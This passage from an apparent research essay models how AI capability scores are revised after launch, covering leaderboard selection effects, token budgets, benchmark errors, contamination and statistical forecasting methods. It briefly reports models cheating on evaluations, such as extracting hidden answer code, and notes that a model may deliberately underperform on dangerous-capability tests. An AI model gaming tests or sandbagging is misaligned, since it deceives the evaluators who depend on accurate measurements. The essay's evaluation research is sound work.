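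For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted two identical copies of a small model to Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. The copies were rated 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. A developer who could publish only the better rating would have gained 17 points by submitting the same model twice. The site let some companies do something similar by testing several variants privately and publishing one. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models. Those variants may have differed in quality, so any gain from choosing the best may have been part real improvement and part luck.

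Luck affects scores more when there are few tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 extremely hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems in each run, and eight different problems across the two. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original time horizon study had only 14 tasks that would take a person between one and four hours. One more success on those 14 tasks raises the score on them by about 7 percentage points.

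Held-out tasks can separate luck from real improvement. The evaluator chooses the best method on one set of tasks, then scores only that method on a separate set. Its score will tend to fall back to the average if it won by luck, but it will keep its lead if it really is better.

Usually it will keep part of its lead. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 4 points and luck has a standard deviation of 3. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of

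$$\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$$

The best of 30 would again appear to be about 10.2 points better than average. On new tasks, it would keep on average

$$\frac{4^2}{4^2 + 3^2} = 64\%$$

of that lead, or about 6.5 points.

Rerunning the winning method on the old tasks is a weaker check, because it removes the luck of individual attempts but not the advantage of a prompt written for those tasks. Testing all 30 methods on the held-out tasks and reporting the best score would bring back the bias from picking the highest score. METR avoids most of this by keeping its development and test tasks separate.

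### When the launch team has already searched hard

A well-funded developer may leave little for anyone else to find. Its staff know the model well, can fine-tune it freely and can test versions without safety training. If the scores from different methods have a standard deviation of 5 points and the developer has tried 100 methods, trying another 200 would raise the best score by less than 2 points on average. METR did not get longer time horizons from commercial scaffolds, which also fits this view. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that future models may depend less on scaffolds because developers will train them to work as agents, though they call this very uncertain.

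In the most famous example of a large revision, GPT-4 Turbo's score on memory flaws rose from 5% to 71%, and to 100% with several attempts. The initial 5% came from a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, not from OpenAI's own launch tests. The revision shows how far a poorly elicited score can rise, but it is weak evidence that a score will rise as much when the developer has already worked hard to raise it.

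However, a developer can approach the ceiling only for the budgets and methods it has tried. Some models in AISI's tests were still improving at 100 million tokens, so even a thorough search for scaffolds at 10 million would have underestimated what an attacker could do with a larger budget. Developers also have less commercial reason to improve a model at cyber attacks than at ordinary programming. Barnett and Thiergart also warn that a model may deliberately underperform if it recognises a test of dangerous capabilities.

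A developer could support its claim by publishing the best held-out score after each new elicitation method it tried. If the last 50 methods added nothing, more methods of the same kind would probably add little. A different kind of method could still raise the score, such as fine-tuning when the team had only changed prompts. The expected revision should therefore be small when a developer has searched widely with a generous budget, and much larger for a capability that few people have tried to elicit.

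### Corrections that lower a score

The argument for upward revisions applies only to $E$, the part of a revision that comes from better elicitation. Corrections to the statistics, tasks or scoring can move a result in either direction.

METR's removal of a penalty term from its code, which cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, is a clear downward revision. But the same correction generally raised 80% horizons. In METR's model,

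$$\text{80\% horizon} = h \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The penalty made $\beta$ too small. Suppose that removing it changes a model's $h$ from 12 hours to 10 and its $\beta$ from 0.8 to 1. The 50% horizon falls by 17%, while the 80% horizon rises from 2.1 hours to 2.5.

A model's time horizon can fall when its results improve. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed, including some it had actually failed, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The fitted curve for a strong model predicts success on almost every very short task, so a few failures on those tasks make the whole curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The rule that better methods can't lower the best score therefore applies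 to success rates on fixed tasks, but not always to time horizons.

METR has also probably overestimated how long people need for many of its longest tasks. When estimates are noisy, the highest ones tend to be too high, just as the best of many scores tends to be. A rough correction reduced the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

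Mistakes in a benchmark can also make scores too low, because a model gets no credit for a correct solution if the answer key is wrong. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that an audit of FrontierMath found errors in 42% of its problems. All scores were higher on the corrected version, although the ranking of models stayed similar. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the new version corrected 135 problems and dropped another 12.

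Epoch AI allows for this when it includes old FrontierMath results in its index of model capabilities. It estimates that 43% of the problems in the main set were faulty, so the highest possible score was about 57%. A model that scored 40% on the old version would get an adjusted score of

$$\frac{40}{1 - 0.43} \approx 70\%$$

None of this large upward revision comes from better elicitation, so using it to forecast the effect of better scaffolds would give far too high an estimate.

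Cheating makes scores too high. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

When METR counted cheating as failure, its usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% horizon of about 11 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval is so wide because the exclusion removed all the data for several long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. An evaluator who noticed the cheating only after publishing the highest figure might have to cut it by more than 95%. But the lowest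 figure may be too low, since the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly.

AISI found that every leading model in its cyber tests tried to cheat, according to The Decoder. The rate ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models didn't clearly cheat more often, and AISI thinks training methods account for much of the difference. An evaluator therefore can't correct for cheating by subtracting the same number of points from every model's score.

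Contamination has a similar effect. It occurs when the answers were in a model's training data or the model can find them during the test. Testers at NIST, the US standards agency, found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task from the hacking benchmark Cybench by finding a solution online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. Cybench has 40 tasks, so the three cases raised GPT-5's score by at most 7.5 percentage points. NIST also cites a test in which blocking a website that hosted many of the benchmarks reduced a model's performance by about 15%.

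*Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes a similar problem at the security company Endor Labs. Claude Opus 4.8 and other new models at first did well on the company's benchmark, but a closer review found that some scores were too high because the agents had found leaked files or recalled fixes by the software's own developers.

Contamination can also produce a false upward revision. The weights don't change after launch, but people keep publishing solutions online. If the model can search the web, it may score higher a year later because it can now look up the answers.

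Held-out tasks help here too. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of its 48 hardest problems, while Epoch AI holds out the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 at least once, and five of those were held out, so it solved 25% of the held-out problems and 11% of the problems OpenAI has access to. With so few problems the difference may be luck, but there is no sign that OpenAI's access raised the score.

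### Which models get a second test

Published retests probably exaggerate the typical revision. Researchers have more reason to retest a famous model than an obscure one, and a jump like GPT-4 Turbo's is much more likely to attract attention than a rise from 41% to 42%.

Suppose revisions average 5 points with a standard deviation of 8, and researchers publish only those above the average. The published revisions would then average

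$$5 + 0.8 \times 8 \approx 11$$

points, more than twice the true figure. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how strong the selection is. The published gains aren't all dramatic, however. Barnett and Thiergart point out that benchmarks without sudden jumps often still show steady, significant improvement when people retest the same model.

METR reduces one kind of selection by publishing every time horizon it has confidence in once the model is public. But it can't test every model, and it tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess the risks of AI acting autonomously. After its update in May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If evaluators hold back results that are too high to measure well, the published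 record could understate how much estimates for the most capable models are revised.

Some models never get a second test because they are no longer available. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had, without announcing it, almost entirely stopped showing users 205 of its 243 public models. Its official list of retired models included only 47. Of the 205 models, 64% had public weights, so researchers could still test them elsewhere. When a developer withdraws a closed model, outsiders can't retest it. If developers withdraw weaker models sooner, later data will come mostly from the stronger ones.

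A retest is also hard to interpret if nobody recorded the original conditions. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 academic papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields. They used a language model to extract details from the papers, and had the full text for about a quarter of them. The table shows how many of the full-text papers reported each detail, counting only those to which the detail applied.

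| Detail of the test | Papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| When the test took place | 18.4% |
| Whether the model could use tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

Without a test date, nobody can say how many months a revision took. If a paper doesn't report whether the model had tools, a later researcher who provides them can't tell whether the tools caused a higher score.

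An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts also drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. A reader who later sees a better result from a newer model could easily mistake it for a revision of the earlier result.

The audit didn't cover reports on dangerous capabilities, and specialist evaluators may keep better records. But many published evaluations of leading models also leave out the token budget, so the problem extends beyond applied research. The share of papers that gave every applicable setting rose only from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026. To repeat one of the other 97%, a researcher would have to guess at least one setting, and the effect of a wrong guess could be mistaken for a change in what the model can do.

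## A statistical model for revising evaluation results

Even evaluators who have kept good records and retested some of their old models need a rule for turning a new model's launch score into an estimate of what the model can do. Economists have a similar problem each time a first growth figure comes out, because they already have a forecast for the quarter and know the figure will change.

### How economists combine early figures

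Croushore traces one US figure, consumer spending growth in the second quarter of 1973, through 138 vintages. The first estimate was 0.8%. Revisions lowered it to −1.3% by 1982 and raised it back to −0.2% in 2003. Because a figure can still change after 30 years, many models treat true growth as unobserved and each vintage as evidence about it.

Howrey, whose 1978 work Croushore lists among the early models of US revisions, worked out how a forecaster should use preliminary data. The forecaster has a forecast $f$, based on earlier quarters, and a preliminary figure $p$. If the errors in the two are unrelated, the best estimate is

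$$\hat{x} = f + K(p - f), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_p^2}$$

Here $\sigma_f$ is the typical error of the forecast and $\sigma_p$ is the typical error of the preliminary figure. Suppose the forecast was 2% with a typical error of 2 points, and the preliminary figure is 5% with a typical error of 1 point. Then $K$ is 0.8 and the best estimate is 4.4%. If the preliminary figure also had a typical error of 2 points, $K$ would be 0.5 and the best estimate would be 3.5%.

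A Kalman filter repeats this step whenever a new figure arrives. Conrad and Corrado used one in 1979 to improve the US government's retail sales data. Their work is one of the four real-time successes on Croushore's list.

This formula for $K$ assumes that revisions remove noise. If the agency has already used everything in the forecast and published its own best estimate, revisions are news and the forecaster should simply accept the published figure. Most data fall somewhere in between. Jacobs and van Norden therefore built a model in 2011 that allows for both, and Jacobs, Sarferaz and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling Multivariate Data Revisions*, extended it to several statistics at once. For a single statistic, release $i$ for quarter $t$ is

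$$y_t^i = \tilde{y}_t + \nu_t^i + \zeta_t^i$$

where $\tilde{y}_t$ is the truth, $\nu_t^i$ is the news term and $\zeta_t^i$ is noise.

The news term is the effect of information that the agency doesn't have yet. Suppose true growth is 3%, but a late survey accounts for 0.7 percentage points of that and tax returns for another 0.3. The first release lacks both, so its news term is −1.0. The second release includes the survey but not the tax returns, so its news term is −0.3. If the first release also contains a random error of +0.4, the agency publishes 2.4%.

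The model also separates two easily confused patterns of error. Errors in successive releases of one quarter may be similar because the agency tends to revise each quarter upwards over several releases. Errors in neighbouring quarters may also be similar, for example when annual tax returns move all of a year's quarters in the same direction. AI evaluations probably have both patterns. A low token cap can hold down every score for one AI model until someone raises the cap, and a new public scaffold can raise the scores of many AI models in the same month.

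Jacobs and colleagues designed their model for regular early revisions. They consider revisions caused by changes in statistical methods much harder to handle, and adjusted their Swiss trade data to remove them. The model may therefore work less well for capability evaluations, because new scaffolds appear less regularly than new survey results.

A model developed at the Bank of England by Cunningham and colleagues, published in 2012, describes how figures mature. In simplified notation, the $n$th release for a quarter is

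$$y^n = \tilde{y} + c\,\lambda^{\,n-1} + v^n, \qquad \text{Var}(v^n) = \sigma^2 \delta^{\,n-1}$$

where $\lambda$ and $\delta$ are between 0 and 1. The first release has a bias of $c$, and the bias fades with each later release. The random error $v^n$ also shrinks. If $c$ is −0.4 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the bias goes from −0.4 to −0.2 to −0.1. A few numbers describe every release, so researchers can fit the model to a fairly short record. Both features would suit AI evaluations, whose launch scores tend to be too low and whose records are very short.

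### A counterpart for capability evaluations

The following model adapts these ideas to evaluations. It is a new construction, and nobody appears to have fitted or tested it:

$$\theta_{i,h} = \theta_{i,0} + \beta_i \ln\!\left(\frac{B_h}{B_0}\right) + g_i(h) + \varepsilon_{i,h}$$

Here $\theta_{i,0}$ is the capability of AI model $i$ at launch, with the launch team's methods and token budget $B_0$. The later capability, $\theta_{i,h}$, is the capability of the same weights on the same tasks $h$ months later, with token budget $B_h$.

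Capability $\theta$ is either the logarithm of the time horizon or the log-odds of success, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the success rate. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is about as large as a rise from 90% to 93%. A forecast on this scale can't exceed 100% when converted back to a success rate. On the log-horizon scale, going from one hour to two is the same increase as going from ten hours to twenty.

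The slope $\beta_i$ measures how much a larger budget helps. With log horizons, a slope of 0.6 means that doubling the budget makes the horizon about 1.5 times as long. AISI's cyber results imply a slope of roughly that size, since a budget 20 times as large made the horizon six or seven times as long. With log-odds, a constant slope gives an S-shaped curve in percentage terms, the shape we would expect from Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues' explanation of smooth scaling. If an AI model stops improving at some budget, the forecaster should cap $B_h$ at that budget.

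The term $g_i(h)$ is the gain from better methods at a fixed budget. It starts at zero and never falls, because users can always go back to an old method. The simplest version is linear, $g_i(h) = \gamma_i h$ with $\gamma_i \ge 0$. A more realistic version might rise quickly in the first few months, as outsiders try existing methods that the launch team missed, and then more slowly as people invent new ones.

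The error $\varepsilon_{i,h}$ covers everything else that makes the later capability higher or lower than predicted. Evaluators never see $\theta$ itself, only a score that also depends on luck. Write $u_0$ and $u_h$ for the luck in the two tests. The measured revision is then

$$y_h - y_0 = \beta_i \ln\!\left(\frac{B_h}{B_0}\right) + g_i(h) + \varepsilon_{i,h} + u_h - u_0$$

An AI model that scored high by chance at launch will tend to have a smaller revision. If the launch test and the later test each have 100 independent attempts and the success rate is near 50%, chance alone gives the difference between the two scores a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

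Howrey's formula can reduce the effect of luck at launch. The forecast $f$ would come from something known before the test, such as the developer's previous models, and the launch score would replace $p$. With many attempts at many tasks, $K$ would be close to 1 and the formula would hardly change the launch score. This step can't correct for a low cap or a weak scaffold, so the model has two other terms for those.

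Adding the terms assumes that budget and methods work independently. If a larger budget triples the time horizon and a better scaffold makes it 1.5 times as long, the model predicts a horizon 4.5 times as long with both. The true figure could be lower if both changes help with the same tasks, or higher if the new scaffold helps the agent stay on task long enough to use the extra tokens.

### Pooling models that have few retests

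A newly released AI model has no later tests, so nobody can estimate its own $\gamma_i$. Its slope may be uncertain too, if the launch team tried only two or three budgets. A hierarchical prior deals with this by assuming that the slopes of different models come from a common distribution:

$$\beta_i \sim \text{Normal}(\mu + a z_i,\; \tau^2)$$

Here $z_i$ is something known at launch that helps predict the slope, $\mu$ is the average slope when $z_i$ is zero, and $\tau$ is how much slopes vary between otherwise similar models.

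Suppose earlier models had an average slope of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a short capability curve for the new model suggests a slope of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.3. Leaving out $z_i$, the weight on the new model's own data is $0.2^2/(0.2^2 + 0.3^2) \approx 0.31$, which gives a slope of

$$0.6 + 0.31 \times (1.0 - 0.6) \approx 0.72$$

This is Howrey's formula again, with the average of the other models as the forecast. Statisticians call it partial pooling. The growth rate $\gamma_i$ can have a similar prior that excludes negative values.

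The earlier evidence on token budgets suggests three predictors. The first is whether scores were still rising at the largest budget the launch team tried, as they were for every AI model on AISI's capture-the-flag challenges and for none on HealthBench. The second is how far agents can check their own work, for instance by running code. The third is task length, because a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. With only a dozen retested models, a forecaster could estimate the effect of one or two predictors at most.

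AISI has already built software that does this kind of pooling for ordinary test results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of hierarchical models that group attempts by task, subject and AI model. The software is meant for expensive tests, including those with fewer than 20 results each.

One demonstration used 11,650 attempts by four AI models at the 165 tasks in GAIA, a test of general assistants. On most tasks, models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a shared distribution, fitted these results better than one that did not. Because repeated attempts at a task usually give the same result, a retest with ten attempts at each of 20 tasks provides much less information than one with a single attempt at each of 200 tasks.

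The demonstration also supports giving each AI model its own slope. More reasoning effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini on easy, medium and hard tasks, but helped o1 only on easy and medium ones. A single average slope would have hidden that difference.

A later paper, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared the hierarchical model with a method that resamples whole groups of results. The hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

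In the HiBayES paper, Luettgau and colleagues treat two AI models as equivalent if the 95% interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. Using this rule for revisions would be risky. Suppose the launch test gives an interval of 37% to 43%, and a small retest gives 30% to 70%. Under the rule, the two results would count as equivalent, although the retest's best estimate is about ten points higher. It would be better to estimate the revision directly and report an interval for it.

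Luettgau and colleagues suggest using the results of each analysis as the prior for the next. They also suggest using one AI model's results to predict those of an untested model from the same developer. The examples in their paper have no term for months since release. Adding that term and the token budget would produce something close to the revision model above.

### An early forecast of gains from better methods

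The methods term is the hardest to estimate. Lifland, Becker and Campos (2024), in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to forecast almost the same quantity, how much an AI model would improve from enhancements developed after its release. They wanted to know how dangerous a model might become if its developer published the weights or someone stole them.

They started with the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues had collected, added others, and adjusted each one by judgement to fit an imaginary "average task". They then used publication dates to work out which enhancements existed at each point in time. Two enhancements often do some of the same work, so multiplying their gains would exaggerate the total. Lifland and colleagues therefore sorted the five types of enhancement from the largest gain, $C_0$, to the smallest, $C_4$, and discounted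 all but the largest:

$$\text{total gain} = C_0 \times C_1^{M} \times C_2^{M^2} \times C_3^{M^3} \times C_4^{M^4}$$

With their preferred value of $M = 0.6$, two types with gains of 100 and 10 would give a combined gain of about 400 instead of 1,000.

The estimated total grew about tenfold a year, so each year of new enhancements had about the same effect as training with ten times the compute. But this estimate depends heavily on $M$, which was chosen mostly by judgement. With $M = 0.3$, the gain was about fourfold a year, and with $M = 0.8$ it was about fortyfold.

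Applying the formula to Lifland and colleagues' final figures for each type gives a total gain of roughly 45,000 by late 2023, which is hard to believe for any one AI model. They point out that no enhancement could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, and conclude that the gain on that task must be less than 10,000.

The individual gains came from different AI models on different tests, and researchers tend to publish a method's results on tasks where it works well. The forecast also counted enhancements that used up to 100 times as much compute when the model ran, so it mixed the effect of more compute with the effect of better methods. But it probably missed many enhancements, and Lifland and colleagues guessed that these problems would roughly cancel.

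They warned readers not to take the figure too seriously and called for experiments that keep the AI model fixed and measure its performance directly on tests relevant to dangerous capabilities. Such experiments would also give $g_i(h)$ in usable units, since compute-equivalent gains don't convert easily into time horizons or success rates. Until someone runs them, the forecast mainly supports a wide prior for $\gamma_i$ that includes large gains.

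### A table of revision factors

Insurers have a much simpler way to correct early figures. Someone hurt in an accident this year may not make a claim until next year, so at the end of the year the insurer knows only part of what the year's accidents will cost. To estimate the total, it calculates the average factor by which earlier years' claims grew after the same point, then multiplies this year's figure by that factor. Actuaries call this the chain-ladder method.

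An evaluator could do the same with time horizons. The table shows 50% horizons in hours, and all the numbers are invented.

| Model | At launch | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| B | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| C | 5.0 | 7.0 | not yet known |
| D | 8.0 | not yet known | not yet known |

In the first six months, the horizons of the first three models grew by factors of 1.5, 1.6 and 1.4, an average of 1.5. In the next six months, A and B each grew by a factor of 1.2. The forecast for D after a year is therefore

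$$8.0 \times 1.5 \times 1.2 = 14.4 \text{ hours}$$

The table needs no statistical software, and anyone can see which retests produced the forecast. It would also make a good benchmark for the longer model. If the longer model can't predict new retests better than the table, the extra terms aren't helping.

The main weakness of this approach is that each factor combines the effects of larger budgets, better methods and luck. If D's launch team used ten times as many tokens as the earlier teams, the average factor would probably be too high for D. A new scaffold also affects A, B, C and D at different ages, so it raises the factors in several columns at once. Insurers have the same problem when a court ruling makes every open claim more expensive.

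Insurance claims for a given year eventually stop coming in, but people may keep finding better ways to use an AI model for as long as they use it. The table gives no basis for a forecast beyond its last column.

### Why a single retest is not enough

Suppose evaluators retest each AI model once, a year after release. In 2025, a 2024 model's measured horizon is 1.5 times as long as at launch. In 2026, a 2025 model's is twice as long as at launch. Newer models may benefit more from better methods. Or methods may have improved faster in the second year, in which case the older model would have gained just as much from them. Evaluators can't tell which explanation is right from these two retests, because the model and the year changed together.

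The explanations lead to different forecasts for a model released in 2026. If newer models benefit more, its horizon might more than double in a year. If 2026 was an unusually good year for scaffolds, its horizon might grow by a factor of only 1.5. A second retest of the 2024 model would help show which explanation is right, but more tasks or more attempts wouldn't settle the question.

Economists have a similar identification problem. *News, Noise, and Estimates of the "True" Unobserved State of the Economy* (Fixler and Nalewaik, 2007) studies two measures of the US economy, one based on spending and one on income. The two should be equal in principle, but their growth rates often differ. A measure with extra variation deserves less weight if that variation is noise, but more if it is real information missing from the other measure.

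Fixler and Nalewaik proved that almost any choice of weights is correct under some assumption about how much of the variation is noise, because the model has six unknowns and the data provide only three numbers (two variances and a covariance). To narrow the choice, they looked at revisions. The first estimates of income growth had almost no variation of their own, and most of that variation appeared only after the agency revised them. Since revisions probably add information, they concluded that the income measure should get more weight.

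If two organisations tested the same AI models and one reported more varied scores, that organisation might be making too few attempts, or it might be better at getting strong models to show what they can do. Repeated runs would show how much of the variation is luck, and later tests would show whose launch scores were closer to the eventual ones.

With few retests, it is also hard to say how uncertain a forecast should be. With five retested models, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of their revisions runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimated value, even if the revisions are normally distributed. The width of the forecast would then depend largely on the prior.

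Saturated tasks cause another difficulty. If an AI model succeeds in all 40 independent attempts, its true success rate could be 93% or 99.9%, which are far apart on the log-odds scale. A later test also cannot show an improvement on a perfect launch score.

Harder tasks can solve this if evaluators have a way to connect them with the old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, although only about a fifth of the possible combinations had a score. They assumed that

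$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Adding the same number to every $C$ and $D$ changes none of the predicted scores, so Ho and colleagues simply set the difficulty of one benchmark to zero. This kind of ambiguity is harmless because it affects only the labels on the scale.

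Their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in METR's log time horizons, which suggests that the scale could be used to continue a revision record on a harder benchmark once the first is saturated. But many of the scores came from outside sources that had used different scaffolds for different models. The estimate of $C$ therefore includes some of the effect of the scaffold, which a study of revisions needs to separate out. The scale is also least reliable for the hardest benchmarks. Few models had done well on them, and Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated how difficult these benchmarks are.

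Retired models can no longer be retested, so they leave permanent gaps in the data. A prior can fill these gaps, but if the remaining models have unusual revisions, the filled-in values will all be wrong in the same direction.

### Testing old and new models with old and new methods

Evaluators can best separate the effect of newer models from that of better methods by using a crossed design, testing both old and new models with both old and new methods. The next table continues the example of the two retests, again with invented horizons in hours. Every test uses the same tasks and token budget.

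| Model | Methods from 2025 | Methods from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Released in 2024 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Released in 2025 | 4 | 8 |

The newer methods make the older model's horizon 1.5 times as long and the newer model's twice as long. The older model's horizon also grew by a factor of 1.5 the year before, so there is no sign that methods improved faster in 2026. In this example, the newer model benefits more from the newer methods. An evaluator who tested the older model only in 2025 and the newer one only in 2026 would have seen the horizon rise from 1.5 hours to 8, but couldn't have told how much of the increase came from the model and how much from the methods.

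The difference between two models' gains is harder to measure than their average gain. With success rates near 50% and 100 independent attempts in each of the four tests, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for the average gain from the newer methods and about 10 for the difference between the two models' gains. Evaluators would need four times as many attempts to measure the difference as precisely as the average.

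In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that testing with several scaffolds is worth the expense. They analysed nearly 30,000 attempts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering nine benchmarks with two or three scaffolds each. They measured the reliability of rankings from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking reflects only lasting differences. Reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of model and scaffold combinations, but 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of models alone.

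More tasks would have helped very little. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking is still at most

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2 / n_a}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variation due to lasting differences between models, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variation due to some scaffolds suiting some models better, and $n_a$ is the number of scaffolds. If $\sigma_M^2$ and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ are equal, the limit is 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.8 with four. In the leaderboard data, Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by no more than about 0.1.

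They also warn that a prior can't make up for a lack of overlap between groups of results. If evaluators tested one set of models only with 2025 scaffolds and another set only with 2026 scaffolds, the analysis would have no evidence connecting the two. Evaluators could connect them by retesting a few reference models with each year's methods, without testing every model with every method. Hardy and colleagues studied rankings at one time, not revisions, so nobody yet knows how many reference models a forecaster would need.

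Covering several token budgets adds little to the cost, since runs with a large budget also give the scores at smaller budgets. Using fewer tasks could free up money for more scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues estimate that using about 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks would cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set, and would still rank models with a reliability of about 0.71.

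Evaluators would need to run these experiments in the same way each time. In July 2025, the AI Security Institute published a protocol for its own elicitation experiments. Under the protocol, researchers choose a suitable baseline, run a pilot study and keep the test answers out of the material used to develop a method. Guidance for third-party evaluators from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, also covers elicitation experiments.

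Under the AISI protocol, researchers also report methods that didn't work, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat them. Forecasters also need these failures to estimate the average gain from trying a new method. If one new scaffold adds ten points and four others add nothing, the average gain is two points, but a forecaster who saw only the success would estimate ten.

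## A worked correction, from a launch score to a forecast

Published time horizons are already enough to estimate one part of the revision model, the effect of a larger token budget. The example below uses that estimate to correct the launch score of a hypothetical AI model. The method is new, and several of its numbers are assumptions.

### The budget slope in published results

The slope comes from AISI's 80% cyber horizons at two token counts. Between 2.5 million and 50 million tokens, the horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours for one recent model and from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the frontier.

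Doublings are the easiest unit for comparing these figures. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is

$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{50}{2.5}\right) \approx 4.32 \text{ doublings}$$

The slope is the number of times the horizon doubled, divided by the number of times the budget doubled. For the two AISI results it is

$$\frac{\log_2(240/40)}{4.32} = \frac{2.58}{4.32} \approx 0.60 \qquad \frac{\log_2(14/2)}{4.32} = \frac{2.81}{4.32} \approx 0.65$$

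The example uses 0.62, which is about the average.

The two slopes agree less closely than they seem to, because AISI rounded the horizons. If "around 40 minutes" could mean 35 to 45 minutes and "around 4 hours" could mean 3.5 to 4.5 hours, the first slope could be anything from 0.51 to 0.68. The second slope depends on the 14-hour horizon, which is less reliable.

Lyptus Research's results give a higher slope. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget went from 2 million to 10 million tokens:

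$$\frac{\log_2(10.5/3.1)}{\log_2(10/2)} = \frac{1.76}{2.32} \approx 0.76$$

This is probably too high because Lyptus reran only the failed tasks, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. Under the earlier assumptions, the second attempt alone could have raised the horizon to about 8.6 hours, and the extra tokens would then account for a slope of only about 0.12. Because the slope could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.76, the Lyptus result is too ambiguous to include in the average.

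### A forecast for an invented model

Suppose an evaluator reports that a new model has an 80% horizon of 1 hour on similar cyber tasks, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. A regulator wants to know the horizon of the same weights, in the same scaffold, at 50 million tokens. The launch horizon lies between AISI's horizons of 40 minutes and 2 hours, so the published slopes are at least relevant.

The central forecast is

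$$0.62 \times 4.32 = 2.68 \text{ doublings} \qquad 1 \text{ hour} \times 2^{2.68} \approx 6.4 \text{ hours}$$

The forecast could be wrong because this model has a different slope, or because the launch test measured its horizon badly. Too few results have been published to estimate the size of either error.

With an assumed standard deviation of 0.15, the model's slope has an 80% chance of being between 0.43 and 0.81. AISI's two slopes differ by only 0.05, but two results are a poor guide to how much slopes vary.

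This example assumes that the error in the launch horizon has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, so the measured horizon is typically off by a factor of about 1.4. As a rough comparison, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses 50 mathematical programming puzzles to estimate a 50% horizon of 3.38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 90% interval from 1.77 to 9.25 hours. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.73 doublings, but only three or four of the puzzles were longer than the horizon. The 80% horizons, at 1 to 1.35 hours, rest on many more puzzles and should be more precise, so 0.5 is reasonable for a 1-hour horizon.

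An error in the slope matters more when the forecast covers more doublings, so its standard deviation has to be multiplied by 4.32:

$$0.15 \times 4.32 \approx 0.65 \text{ doublings}$$

If the two errors are independent, the total is

$$\sqrt{0.65^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.82 \text{ doublings}$$

For a bell curve, 80% of outcomes lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle. Here that is 1.05 doublings either way, or a factor of about 2.07:

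$$\frac{6.4}{2.07} \approx 3.1 \text{ hours} \qquad 6.4 \times 2.07 \approx 13.3 \text{ hours}$$

Suppose the regulator is worried about horizons above 8 hours. Eight hours is exactly 3 doublings above the launch horizon, and the central forecast is 2.68, so the threshold is 0.39 standard deviations above the middle:

$$\frac{3 - 2.68}{0.82} \approx 0.39$$

About 35% of a bell curve's area lies above that point, so a model with a measured horizon of 1 hour would have about a one in three chance of exceeding 8 hours with the larger budget.

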